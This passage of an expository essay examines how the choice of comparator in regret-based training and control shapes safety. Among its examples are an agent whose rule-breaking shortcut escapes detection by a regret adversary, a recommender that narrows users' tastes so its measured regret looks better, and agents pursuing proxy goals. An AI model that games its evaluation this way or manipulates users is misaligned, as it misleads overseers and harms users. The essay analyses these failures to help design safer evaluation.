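Fixing the odds in advance removes the irreducible part of the regret. Suppose a designer assumes that L and R are equally likely and uses one Bayes-optimal policy as the comparator in every level. If that policy tosses a coin at the junction, it earns 0.5 in L, 0.5 in R and 1 in the lit level. The agent with the bad habit now has a regret of 0 in L and R and 0.4 in the lit level, so an adversary would choose the lit level and expose the habit. However, the Bayes-optimal policy is usually too hard to compute exactly, because the number of possible policies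 grows exponentially with the length of the task.

The regret must also stay separate for each level, because an average can hide rare failures, as it did for the corner-seeking mouse. Kleine Buening and colleagues define regret against the Bayes-optimal policy as an average over the prior. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses the best policy for the actual task as its comparator, to protect against the worst task. With that comparator, however, the algorithm with the lowest regret is generally not the Bayes-optimal one.

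### An adversary that spins the camera

In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) use a regret-seeking adversary to improve a model that predicts video of the game Minecraft from a player's actions. The adversary plays the game and earns a reward when the predicted frames differ from the real ones, while a penalty keeps its behaviour close to that of a fixed reference player. The researchers then retrain the model on a mixture of ordinary footage and the recordings with the highest scores, which depend mostly on prediction error. They call the prediction error "regret", so the comparator is in effect a predictor that already knows what the game will show next.

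When the penalty was weak, the adversary learned to swing the camera about, and late in training it moved the camera about twice as much as in the other runs. The average error of the stored recordings stayed high in that run. In the successful runs with a stronger penalty, the error rose as the adversary found hard cases and then fell as the model learned from them.

Some of this may well be irreducible regret, since a fast turn can reveal terrain the model has never seen, which no predictor could draw exactly. But the paper's account is inconsistent. One passage describes the camera-swinging as "technically learnable" but a waste of the model's capacity, while another says that it inflates error without yielding learnable dynamics. A persistently high error fits both descriptions, and would also fit an adversary that finds new material faster than the model can learn it. Training the model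 on a fixed set of these recordings until the error levelled off would help separate the explanations. Güzel and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a test where the unlearnable part of the prediction error is known exactly. An agent explores a grid where each cell shows 200 black or white pixels. The pattern is fixed in half the cells and random on every visit in the other half. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, so the error in the random cells can't fall below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent that makes this prediction has a regret of 7.07 relative to a perfect predictor, however long it trains, but zero regret relative to the best predictor that doesn't know the future. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes how agents that seek out prediction error get stuck on this kind of noise, like the adversary in the earlier example that never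 leaves the dark junction.

PROWL's penalty leaves the comparator as it is and limits where the adversary can go. With a moderate penalty, the average error on three tasks that the model hadn't trained on was 0.629, compared with 0.645 for a model that received the same amount of extra training on the reference player's recordings. But a tighter limit can keep the adversary away from unusual situations. The run with the strongest penalty found fewer new combinations of actions than runs with a moderate one. An adversary looking for a proxy goal would face the same trade-off, because an ordinary player may rarely reach the levels that expose the goal.

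## Whether the comparator must obey the safety rules

A comparator may outperform an agent because it knows more or because it does things the agent is forbidden to do. In the table of two levels, policy A returned 9 in the easy level and 2 in the hard one, policy B returned 6 and 3, and the oracle returned 10 and 3. Now suppose the hard level contains a shortcut through a restricted area. Taking it would return 8, but a safety rule forbids it. Policies A and B obey the rule. If the oracle doesn't, it returns 10 and 8.

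A's regrets are now 1 and 6, and B's are 4 and 5. The minimax rule therefore selects B, although it selected A when the oracle obeyed the safety rule. Neither policy has changed or uses the shortcut. The designer loses 3 points in the easy level to gain 1 in the hard level because of an option that no permitted policy can take. The choice flips once the shortcut is worth more than 6, since A has the lower worst-case regret only while the oracle earns over 4 points more in the easy level than in the hard one.

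The choice of comparator also changes the curriculum. An agent playing B loses 4 points in the easy level and none in the hard one, where no permitted policy does better. But an adversary that uses the rule-breaking oracle measures a regret of 5 in the hard level and keeps sending the agent there. For an agent that obeys the rule, this regret is irreducible, like the regret at the dark junction, and it can mask any bad habit that causes a regret below 5 in other levels.

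If nothing in the simulator blocks the shortcut, the adversary also gives the agent extra practice in the level where breaking the rule earns a higher return. The shortcut returns 8 whichever comparator is used, so the comparator doesn't create this incentive and only determines how often the agent encounters it.

A designer can end up with a rule-breaking comparator by accident. A shortest-path solver ignores any rule that nobody wrote into it. The agent's best return so far can also come from breaking a rule. If the agent crossed the restricted area once, early in training, and earned 8, every later attempt that obeys the rule and earns 3 has a regret of 5. To prevent this, the program would have to exclude episodes with violations when it records the best return.

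### An old objection to minimax regret

The flip from A to B shows a known flaw in minimax regret. A choice rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if adding an option never changes the choice, unless the new option is itself chosen. According to lecture slides from cemmap, an econometrics research centre in London, the statistician Herman Chernoff argued against minimax regret in 1954 because it sometimes violates this condition.

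Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show how easily the violation arises. If an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make the original option the minimax regret choice. The extra option should be so good in that scenario that every original option has its largest regret there, and so bad in another scenario that nobody would choose it. Adding an option that returns 8 in the hard level and −20 in the easy one gets B selected. Adding one that returns 20 in the easy level and −20 in the hard one instead gets A selected, because A's worst regret against the best available option in each level is then 11 and B's is 14.

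This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide each year which network reinforcements to start. Anderson and Zachary warn that when firms propose the projects, a firm could influence the result with a proposal it doesn't expect to win. In one of their examples, the rule selects only Y from projects X, Y and Z. If Z becomes unavailable, the rule selects both X and Y.

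One reply to the objection is that the dependence has limits. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses weaker conditions that minimax regret does satisfy. One of them, as Anderson and Zachary put it, is that a new option can't change the choice if some existing option is at least as good in every scenario, unless the new option is itself chosen. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts the same axiom for a version of minimax regret for decisions made in stages. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the axiom rules out the decoy effect, in which people come to prefer an option because a plainly inferior version of it is also on offer.

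This reply works for poor alternatives but not for forbidden ones. A shortcut worth 3 or less in the hard level would leave every regret unchanged. But safety rules mostly forbid actions that would otherwise increase reward, so the forbidden option is likely to be the best one in some level, and the weaker axiom does not cover that case.

A second reply is that a regret rule can avoid this dependence only by relying on probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets, and satisfies independence with at least three options, it must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. The comparator then has no effect on the choice, just as it has none under any fixed average over levels. Stoye treats violations of independence as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity.

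One can also accept that the choice depends on the menu of available actions. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three actions, but once one of them becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the other two. No single preference order describes her, so the formal theory uses a function from menus to choices. This makes it very important to decide what belongs on the menu. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that it is unclear whether even opportunities a person once had and has since passed up belong there.

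Anderson and Zachary also consider changing the comparator to the median option in each scenario. If the options in the hard level return 2, 3 and 8, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 even if the shortcut's return rises from 8 to 800. This makes the rule harder to manipulate. But the guarantee against goal misgeneralization holds only if the comparator is optimal in every level, and the median option is not optimal in every level.

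The sensible approach for a designer of training methods is probably to decide what the agent may do and restrict the comparator to the same options. Savage did this when he let his comparator choose only from the acts open to the person. The objection still applies to permitted options, such as the predictor that was perfect on one distribution and useless on the other, but a forbidden option can no longer change which of two permitted policies ranks higher.

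### When only the comparator obeys

Restricting the oracle creates the opposite problem if the agent can still break the rule. A third policy, S, acts like A in the easy level and takes the shortcut in the hard one.

| Policy | Returns (easy, hard) | Regret against an oracle that obeys | Regret against an oracle that doesn't | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 6 | 0 |
| B | 6, 3 | 4, 0 | 4, 5 | 0 |
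| S | 9, 8 | 1, −5 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Against the oracle that obeys the rule, S has a regret of −5 in the hard level. If the two levels are equally common, its average regret is −2, compared with 1 for A, so the gain from the violation outweighs the point lost in the easy level. Under the minimax rule, S ties with A, because each has a worst regret of 1. An adversary that searches for high regret will never send S to the hard level, where its regret is lowest, so it won't find the violation. Counting negative regret as zero would stop S from getting credit for the violation but wouldn't give the adversary any reason to search for it.

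S also has the lowest regret in the hard level under either oracle, because the choice of comparator can't change how policies rank within a level. The safety rule therefore has to be built into training in some other way.

The designer can include the safety rules in the reward as a penalty for each violation. If the penalty is more than 5, the shortcut earns less than 3, so neither the agent nor the oracle gains from taking it, and the two oracles become the same. With a penalty of 4, the shortcut earns 4 and is still the best option. The designer therefore has to set a penalty that is high enough in every level, including strange ones that only an adversary would find.

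Otherwise, the designer can apply the rule directly to the agent, by removing the forbidden actions or excluding policies that break the rule. Or the designer can measure violations separately from regret against the best rule-abiding policy. S then has an acceptable worst regret of 1 but fails on violations. An adversary can also search for violations directly instead of relying on regret to reveal them.

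### Two clairvoyant controllers

Engineers who design controllers for physical systems have had to make this choice explicitly, because their systems often have limits that must not be exceeded even to improve performance. They usually work with costs instead of returns, so regret is the controller's cost minus the comparator's.

Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control with Minimal Regret*, consider a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state, the controller's input and an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The controller knows how the system works but learns of each disturbance only as it happens, while the clairvoyant comparator knows them all in advance. The cost is the sum of squared deviations of the state and squared inputs, and the aim is to minimise the largest regret over all disturbance sequences of limited total energy. The controller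 must also keep the state and inputs within fixed limits for every disturbance in a given set.

Their main construction uses a clairvoyant controller that may exceed the limits. They first find its optimal response to each disturbance sequence, letting its inputs depend on future disturbances. A single linear formula gives the optimal response for every sequence. They then search for the controller with the smallest maximum regret among linear controllers that respect the limits and can't see the future. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

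In the alternative construction, the clairvoyant controller still sees the future but must keep to the same limits. The second step is unchanged apart from the new comparator, but the first step no longer has one clear answer. Without limits, one clairvoyant controller is best on every sequence, so it has both the lowest average cost and the lowest worst-case cost. Once the limits apply, there may be no such controller. The designer then has to choose between the safe clairvoyant controller that is best on average and the one that is best in the worst case, which may be different. A comparator that obeys the rules may therefore not be an oracle in the full sense, because another safe controller may beat it on some sequences.

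Martin and colleagues tested only the controller that competes with the unconstrained clairvoyant, so their experiments don't measure the effect of changing the comparator. They compared this controller with two standard ones, one designed for low average cost under random noise and the other for low worst-case cost. All three had to respect the same limits. The figures below give each controller's extra cost relative to the best of the three in a stable system with three state variables, run for 30 steps.

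| Disturbance | Designed for average cost | Designed for worst case | Designed for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Best | +21% | +11% |
| Sine wave | +58% | Over +100% | Best |
| Sawtooth | +46% | Over +100% | Best |
| Worst case | +18% | Best | +8% |

In an unstable system, the regret-based controller was again the best, or tied for best, on everything except Gaussian noise and the worst case, where its control cost was 52% and 27% higher than the best alternative's. When Martin and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random disturbance sequences in the stable system, it never exceeded the limits. So a controller designed against a comparator that ignores the safety rules can still obey them, provided the rules are imposed on the controller separately. It may still be a worse controller than one designed against a safe comparator, as in the shortcut example. When obeying the limits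 raises the control cost substantially, the unconstrained clairvoyant has a large advantage, and the optimisation may concentrate on disturbances where a safe controller can do little to reduce that advantage.

The same choice appears when the system is uncertain. In *Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems*, Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2023) let the clairvoyant controller know the true dynamics as well as the disturbances. Computing its behaviour requires those dynamics, which are unknown, so they sample possible systems, compute the clairvoyant response for each, and minimise the largest regret over the sample. They mention that one could also require the clairvoyant controller to be safe. They criticise a rival method that computes a single comparator from a nominal model, because if the model is wrong, even a simple controller with no foresight might beat that comparator.

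### The same rules for both

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control …*, hold the comparator and the learner to the same safety constraints. The learner has to find out how the system responds to its inputs while controlling it. The random disturbances have no upper bound, so no controller can guarantee that a limit is never exceeded. Instead, each limit must hold at each step with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The comparator is the stable linear controller with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy these constraints, chosen with full knowledge of the system.

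The learner works out an optimistic policy, which would perform well if the system turned out to be favourable, then mixes in a policy already known to be safe until it can verify that the mixture meets the constraints. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout with high probability and that total regret after T steps grows roughly in proportion to √T. The best earlier result for systems with several dimensions was T^(2/3), though its constraints had to hold for every possible disturbance. Ignoring constants, regret over a million steps would be 1,000 at the new rate and 10,000 at the earlier one.

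Safety is guaranteed separately, so low regret here means only that the controller lost little performance while learning. But the safety guarantee is no stronger than the rule. With δ at 0.05, both the controller and the comparator could exceed a given limit 50 times in 1,000 steps on average and still comply.

Negative regret doesn't prove that the agent broke the safety rules in this setting, because the comparator is the best *linear* controller that obeys them, and a nonlinear one might obey them and do better. This could happen because a linear controller has to respond in the same proportions near the edge of the safe region as in the middle. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, argue for stronger, nonlinear comparators in constrained problems. For systems with one state variable and one input, they show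 that regret of about √T is possible against any class of nonlinear controllers that meets some natural conditions, if the noise is spread widely enough. For a broader range of noise distributions, they get regret of about T^(2/3).

In a second paper under the same main title, Schiffer and Janson (2025) use truncated linear controllers, which follow a linear rule but cut off the response where it would conflict with the constraint. They again obtain regret of about √T. When the constraint affects what the best controller does, the learner can learn faster than it could without one.

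### A weak class of comparators

A comparator can also be too weak because its designer chose the wrong class of policies. For systems with changing costs, the usual comparator is the best fixed linear controller in hindsight. Hebbar and Langbort (2025) question this choice in *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control*. A stabilising linear controller steers the state towards zero, which works poorly if the cost is lowest elsewhere.

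Suppose the cost at each step is (x − 5)², where x is the state, and there are no disturbances. A linear controller brings the state to 0, where the cost is 25 per step. A constant input can hold the state at 5, where the cost is 0. An agent that holds the state at 4 has a cost of 1 per step, so its regret is −24 per step against the linear controller and 1 per step against the constant input. Only the second comparison shows that the agent is holding the wrong state.

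Hebbar and Langbort propose the best constant input as the comparator. In 20 simulations of 1,000 steps each, with random targets and disturbances, it consistently beat the best controller from a class rich enough to approximate any linear one. Their algorithm ended with negative regret against that richer class. So a class with many more adjustable parameters can be the weaker comparator if none of its members can do what the task needs. A constant input would presumably do badly in tasks where the controller has to react to disturbances.

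*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) gives methods for competing with much broader classes, including any finite list of nonlinear policies. A designer could in principle put only approved policies on such a list. But the proof that the methods' rates are nearly the best possible assumes no limits on the inputs.

### Low regret and unlimited peaks

Even if the comparator is perfectly safe, a low total regret doesn't show that the agent is. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, a paper from August 2026, proves this for a system with a single number x as its state:

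next x = a·x + input + disturbance.

The state x starts at 0, and the disturbance is between −1 and 1 at every step. The multiplier a is fixed but unknown, somewhere between −Δ and Δ. The aim is to keep the peak, the largest distance of x from 0 at any time, as small as possible in the worst case.

Ho shows that the lowest peak a controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ. The controller that achieves it keeps track of every value of a that fits the data and acts as if the middle one were true. In the worst case with Δ = 5, a disturbance first pushes the state from 0 to 1, which reveals nothing about a. The middle value is 0, so the controller does nothing. If a is actually 5 and another full disturbance arrives, the state jumps to 6. That jump reveals a exactly, and the state never goes beyond 1 afterward.

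Ho builds a controller with low regret and no limit on its peak by adding deliberate pushes to this optimal controller. The pushes get larger and come at ever longer intervals. Regret here is the number of mistakes, which are steps where the state is further from 0 than 1 plus a small margin. The comparator knows a and never makes a mistake. After an initial phase with a bounded number of mistakes, each push causes at most three, because a very large state lets the controller estimate a very precisely and recover at once. If the pushes come at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, there are only 19 in the first million steps. Spacing them further apart makes regret grow as slowly as one likes, but the pushes and the peak still grow without limit.

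The optimal controller, in turn, can have very high regret. Let the cost at each step be the state's distance from 0, and let Δ be 5 and a be 1. One disturbance moves the state to 1/6, and no others follow. The state stays at 1/6 because a is 1 and the controller does nothing. Because a disturbance of up to 1 could have occurred at each step, the data fit any a between −5 and 7, so the controller learns nothing and continues to do nothing. The comparator knows a and brings the state back to 0 immediately. After 2,000 steps the controller's regret is 1999/6, or about 333, and it keeps growing linearly, although the state has never been more than 1/6 from 0.

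These two results use different costs, but Ho shows that the conflict doesn't depend on that difference. If the pushes come at doubling intervals and grow with the square root of time, the regret in total distance grows only as √T.

| Controller | Worst-case peak | Regret in mistakes | Regret in total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the peak | 1 + Δ | Bounded | Grows as T |
| The same, with growing pushes | Unlimited | Grows with the number of pushes | Grows at most as √T |

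The dangerous controller looks better when judged by total distance, and its regret grows at the rate that researchers in learning-based control usually consider a success. Hutchinson and colleagues' learner avoids this problem because its constraints apply at every step, regardless of its regret.

The exact results cover only one-dimensional systems in which the controller observes the state perfectly and can apply inputs of any size without penalty, while an adversary picks the disturbances. Ho leaves open the exact answer for systems with more dimensions, and acknowledges that deliberate exploration can be optimal when the objective is a total cost.

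The failure, however, comes more from using a sum as the score than from comparing with another policy. A sum can stay small while one of its terms is very large, so a limit of 1,000 on total regret can't by itself rule out a single deviation of several hundred. If the score were the peak instead of the sum, the comparator would score at most 1, the optimal controller would have a worst-case regret of at least Δ, and the controller with growing pushes would have unlimited regret.

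## Irreversible mistakes and the situations in which the comparator is tested

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to a state that earns 1 at every later step and the other to a state that earns 0, and the agent can never leave either state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the problem to show how much it matters where one tests the comparator.

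Suppose the agent chooses Hell and the comparator would have chosen Heaven. One way to measure regret is to place the comparator in each state the agent reached and compare what the two earn there. Every action in Hell earns 0, so the agent's regret stays at 0. The other way is to run the comparator separately from the start. It then earns 1 at every step after the first, so the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1, or 99 over 100 steps.

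In the cheese mazes, the solver and the antagonist each start every level from the beginning, so their returns include the benefit of their own early choices. A deployed system usually can't be restarted this way. Its designers see only the states that its own actions led to, and it is easiest to test another policy starting from those states.

### External regret and policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, made the distinction precise. Let the reward at step t depend on the current action and possibly on all earlier ones, and write it u_t(a_1, …, a_t). The simplest comparator repeats one action y. Then

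external regret = max over y of Σ [u_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, y) − u_t(a_1, …, a_t)]

policy regret = max over y of Σ [u_t(y, …, y) − u_t(a_1, …, a_t)].

The formulas for external regret and policy regret differ only in the history that precedes the comparator's action. External regret uses the agent's history, while policy regret uses the history the comparator would have created. The two are equal if rewards don't depend on earlier actions.

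When rewards depend on earlier actions, external regret describes an impossible situation, in which the comparator plays its own actions but the environment reacts to the agent's. An agent can then lower its regret by making the comparator do worse. Arora and colleagues give the example of an action that causes every action to have the maximum loss on the next round. An agent that keeps repeating it gets the maximum loss on every later round, but so does every comparator, so external regret stops growing.

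### A recommender that changes its users

Suppose a recommender system narrows its users' tastes and then receives a reward of 0.5 per step. A balanced policy would receive only 0.3 per step from these users, but it would have received 0.8 from users whose tastes had not been narrowed. These figures exclude the period when tastes are changing.

| Policy and users | Reward per step | Reward over 100 steps |
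|---|---|---|
| Recommender, changed users | 0.5 | 50 |
| Balanced policy, changed users | 0.3 | 30 |
| Balanced policy, unchanged users | 0.8 | 80 |

External regret is 30 − 50 = −20, so the recommender appears to beat the balanced policy. Policy regret is 80 − 50 = 30. The difference of 50 is what the balanced policy loses by being tested on the changed users.

If the recommender narrows tastes further, until it earns 0.4 and the balanced policy would earn 0.1 from the same users, external regret falls to −30 and policy regret rises to 40. A designer who selected systems for low external regret would prefer the more manipulative one, even though it earns less.

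An ordinary A/B test can go wrong in the same way. If a company switches some of its current users to the balanced policy, the test will measure 0.3 at first and approach 0.8 only if the users' tastes recover before it ends. Testing the policy on users the recommender has never served would give a better estimate, provided they don't pick up their tastes from existing users.

### How long the environment remembers

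No learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with a variant of Heaven or Hell. Any learner chooses some first action y with a probability p above zero. In an environment where every later step has a loss of 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise, the learner's expected loss over T steps is about pT, while a comparator that repeats any other action has no loss. With two actions, the learner must choose one of them first with a probability of at least ½, so its worst-case policy regret is about T/2 or more. Its external regret is zero, because after the first step the current action doesn't affect the loss.

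The situation improves if the environment forgets. Suppose the reward depends on the current action and only the m actions before it. A learner can then hold each action for a batch of τ steps and treat the batch's average loss as the result of one decision. After the first m steps of a batch, the environment has forgotten everything before it, so the rest of the batch measures what the action earns when someone plays it consistently. If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J decisions, the new one has policy regret of at most

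τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

If T is a million, R(J) is √J and τ is 100, the learner makes 10,000 decisions. Its regret is 100 over those decisions, and therefore 10,000 over all the steps. If m is 5, the middle term adds 50,000, which brings the total to about 60,000, or 0.06 per step. For an algorithm with √T external regret, the best choice of batch length gives policy regret that grows as T^(2/3). In the recommender example, batching means running each policy long enough for tastes to adjust before judging it.

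Low policy regret doesn't imply low external regret either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which the reward depends on the player's previous two actions. If they were the same, repeating that action gives a reward of ½ and switching gives 1. If they differed, every action gives 0. A player who never switches gets ½ per step, as much as any constant action can, so policy regret is zero. External regret is about 50 over 100 steps, because the comparator gets 1 for switching at every step without the reward of 0 that would follow each switch.

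The paper states a stronger theorem, that in some environments low regret of one kind always comes with high regret of the other. The payoffs in its main text don't establish this, because a player who plays each action twice before switching earns 1 and 0 alternately, which also averages ½, and has low regret of both kinds. The example does show that a policy can have high external regret when it is doing as well as any constant action.

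A similar conflict arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. According to *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), if both players keep external regret low, average play converges to mutual defection, which gives each a payoff of 0.2. If both play tit-for-tat, copying the other's last move, they cooperate and each get 0.6, but their external regret grows in proportion to time. It grows because the comparator defects against a partner who is assumed to keep cooperating, whereas a real tit-for-tat partner would defect in return. Liu and colleagues propose a version of policy regret in which the opponents respond to the comparator, and the comparator can also follow a strategy that responds to past play. Under this measure, two players who always play tit-for-tat have low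 regret.

External regret is a safer measure when the other side reacts slowly. Arora and colleagues prove in the 2018 paper that policy regret is also low if both players use algorithms that have low external regret and whose choices change little in response to the last few moves. Several standard algorithms meet this condition, but a malicious opponent does not, nor does a user whose tastes change permanently after one bad week.

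*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends policy regret to games where the learner sees only part of the state and the opponent adapts to the learner's recent policies. The comparator's return is what a fixed policy would earn once the opponent had settled into its response to that policy. The proposed algorithm commits to one policy at a time, for periods that can at most double in length, and abandons it early if the data contradict the model behind it. Because the algorithm changes policy rarely, the opponent's memory of earlier policies adds little regret. Regret grows roughly as √T, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. The proof assumes that the opponent remembers a limited number of policies and responds smoothly to changes in them, and that short runs of observations reveal enough about the hidden state. A further result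 allows memory that never ends but fades geometrically, but none of these results covers permanent effects.

### Comparing one action at a time

A similar problem arises in robust planning. Some planners make worst-case regret easier to compute by using a myopic approximation, which sums the differences between each action's immediate cost and the lowest immediate cost available in the same state.

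Suppose a rescue robot must choose between two routes. The first step into a swamp has a loss of 1, and the rest of that route has a loss of 10. The first step onto a road has a loss of 3, and the rest of that route has a loss of 1. The robot has no choices after the first step. Myopic regret compares each step only with the lowest-loss step available at the time, so it is 0 for the swamp route and 2 for the road. But the total loss is 11 for the swamp route and 4 for the road, so the true regrets are 7 and 0.

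Regret can still be split into steps without this error. Rigter and colleagues define the regret of each action as its immediate cost plus the lowest achievable cost from the next state, minus the lowest achievable cost from the current state. For the step into the swamp, this is 1 + 10 − 4 = 7. Later steps add no regret because the robot can't improve on them, so the full loss is assigned to the action that caused it. In their experiments on medical treatment, disaster rescue and underwater navigation, planners that minimised myopic regret did poorly on true worst-case regret. Comparing actions over several steps at a time helped somewhat.

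This calculation needs a model of where each action leads. An agent that is still learning doesn't have one, and in some environments it can't acquire one safely.

### Learning where some mistakes are permanent

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it falls into a trap and earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by acting, and a wrong first action traps it permanently. Choosing the first action by coin toss gives the lowest worst-case expected regret, about T/2 over T steps.

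An agent at the junction could learn from its mistake if someone restarted it on the same level, but here there is no second attempt.

Most theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the environment has no traps or that the agent regularly returns to the start. A third approach divides time into episodes and, in each one, compares the agent with a policy that takes over at the beginning of that episode. If the agent fell into a trap in an earlier episode, the comparator starts in the trap too, so regret in later episodes doesn't include the loss caused by falling in.

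Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. An agent that takes a fatal action with a probability of 1% per step has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Such a guarantee might be adequate for training in a simulator, but not for operating a spacecraft.

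### What a mentor makes possible

A mentor gives the agent a way to learn about an action without trying it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Let μ_t be the chance that the agent's action avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, and let μ_t^m be the corresponding chance for the mentor's action in the same situation. Then

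regret = (μ_1^m × … × μ_T^m) − (μ_1 × … × μ_T).

The product is the chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent's risk is 0.1% per step. The agent's average extra risk is only 0.1%, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so its regret is 0.63. To keep the total risk at 1%, the agent would need a risk of about 0.001% per step. The usual aim, an average regret that approaches zero, is therefore too weak. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total regret to approach zero as the time horizon grows.

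A mentor alone isn't enough to prevent catastrophes. Even if the mentor never causes one, an agent that asks for help at a rate approaching zero is nearly certain to cause one in the worst case. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples in an ordinary setting with no catastrophes.

Both results use an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor took some action in a similar situation, taking it now adds at most L times the distance between the situations to the risk. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, probably carry similar risks. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues turns this into an algorithm:

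1. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent searches the mentor's past answers for the most similar state in which the mentor took that action.
3. If the distance is more than ε, the agent asks the mentor and does as it is told.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action, and occasionally asks anyway so that the predictions keep improving.

A wrong prediction then adds at most Lε to the risk. With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and 20 wrong predictions, the total added risk is at most 0.02. A smaller ε makes the agent safer, but the agent has to ask more questions because the mentor's answers must cover the space of situations more densely.

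### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid every catastrophe and still be useless. The 2025 paper therefore also gives a guarantee on reward, in environments with no resets and possibly infinitely many states. Here the mentor and the agent run separately from the same start, so choosing Hell has its full regret of T − 1. The proof splits this regret into two parts:

state-based regret = mentor's reward in its own states − what the mentor would earn in the agent's states

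action-based regret = what the mentor would earn in the agent's states − agent's reward.

In Heaven or Hell, the whole regret of 99 is state-based. If the balanced policy is the mentor, the recommender's regret of 30 is the sum of 50 for the state of its users and −20 for its actions.

The proof limits the state-based part of the regret by treating failure to reach the state the mentor's action would have led to as a kind of catastrophe. If the agent's total shortfall on this measure is at most δ over all T steps, then the probability distribution over its states differs from the mentor's by at most δ at any time. With rewards between 0 and 1, the state-based regret is at most Tδ and the action-based regret is at most δ. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the total regret is at most about 50, or 0.05 per step. As T grows, δ approaches zero, and so does the average regret.

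The shortfall δ compares the mentor and the agent in the agent's own states, the same kind of comparison that failed to penalize the agent in Hell. It works here because it accounts for where each action leads and the total shortfall must be small. An agent that chooses Hell has a shortfall of 1 at the first step, and no later behaviour can reduce it.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 534,000 in ten, which is more than half of the steps. The agent does eventually become self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It assumes that the agent sees the full state, knows a class of policies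 that includes the mentor's, and can measure the similarity of states perfectly.

Perfect similarity is a large assumption when the danger is that the agent has learned a proxy goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in CoinRun, a platform game where agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end tend to learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Asking for help consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agents asked only after they had made mistakes. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all. To an agent like this, a level with the coin elsewhere looks familiar, so it has no reason to ask for help.

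### Safe mentors who aren't very good

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor, so a mediocre mentor sets a low standard. Kosoy obtains a stronger result by comparing the agent with the optimal policy. Kosoy's mentor, called an advisor, can perform poorly as long as it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least a small chance of taking an optimal action in every state.

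Suppose an agent can take a slow route worth 0.6, a fast route worth 0.9 or a route that ends in a trap. The mentor takes the slow route 95% of the time and the fast route 5% of the time, for an average of 0.615, and never takes the route to the trap. An agent that matches the mentor's average has no regret against the mentor, but a regret of 0.285 per attempt against the optimum. Kosoy's agent would use the mentor mainly as evidence of which routes are safe, then work out for itself that the fast one is best.

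The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it lets the advisor act. Ignoring constants, which can be large, with an effective horizon of 10,000 steps the total regret against the optimum is on the order of 1,000, and the agent delegates on the order of 10 actions.

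This agent has advantages over the one that can only match its mentor. It knows the reward for each state, the number of states is finite, and it starts with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and assume that the agent never observes rewards, so it has no evidence that the mentor could do better.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

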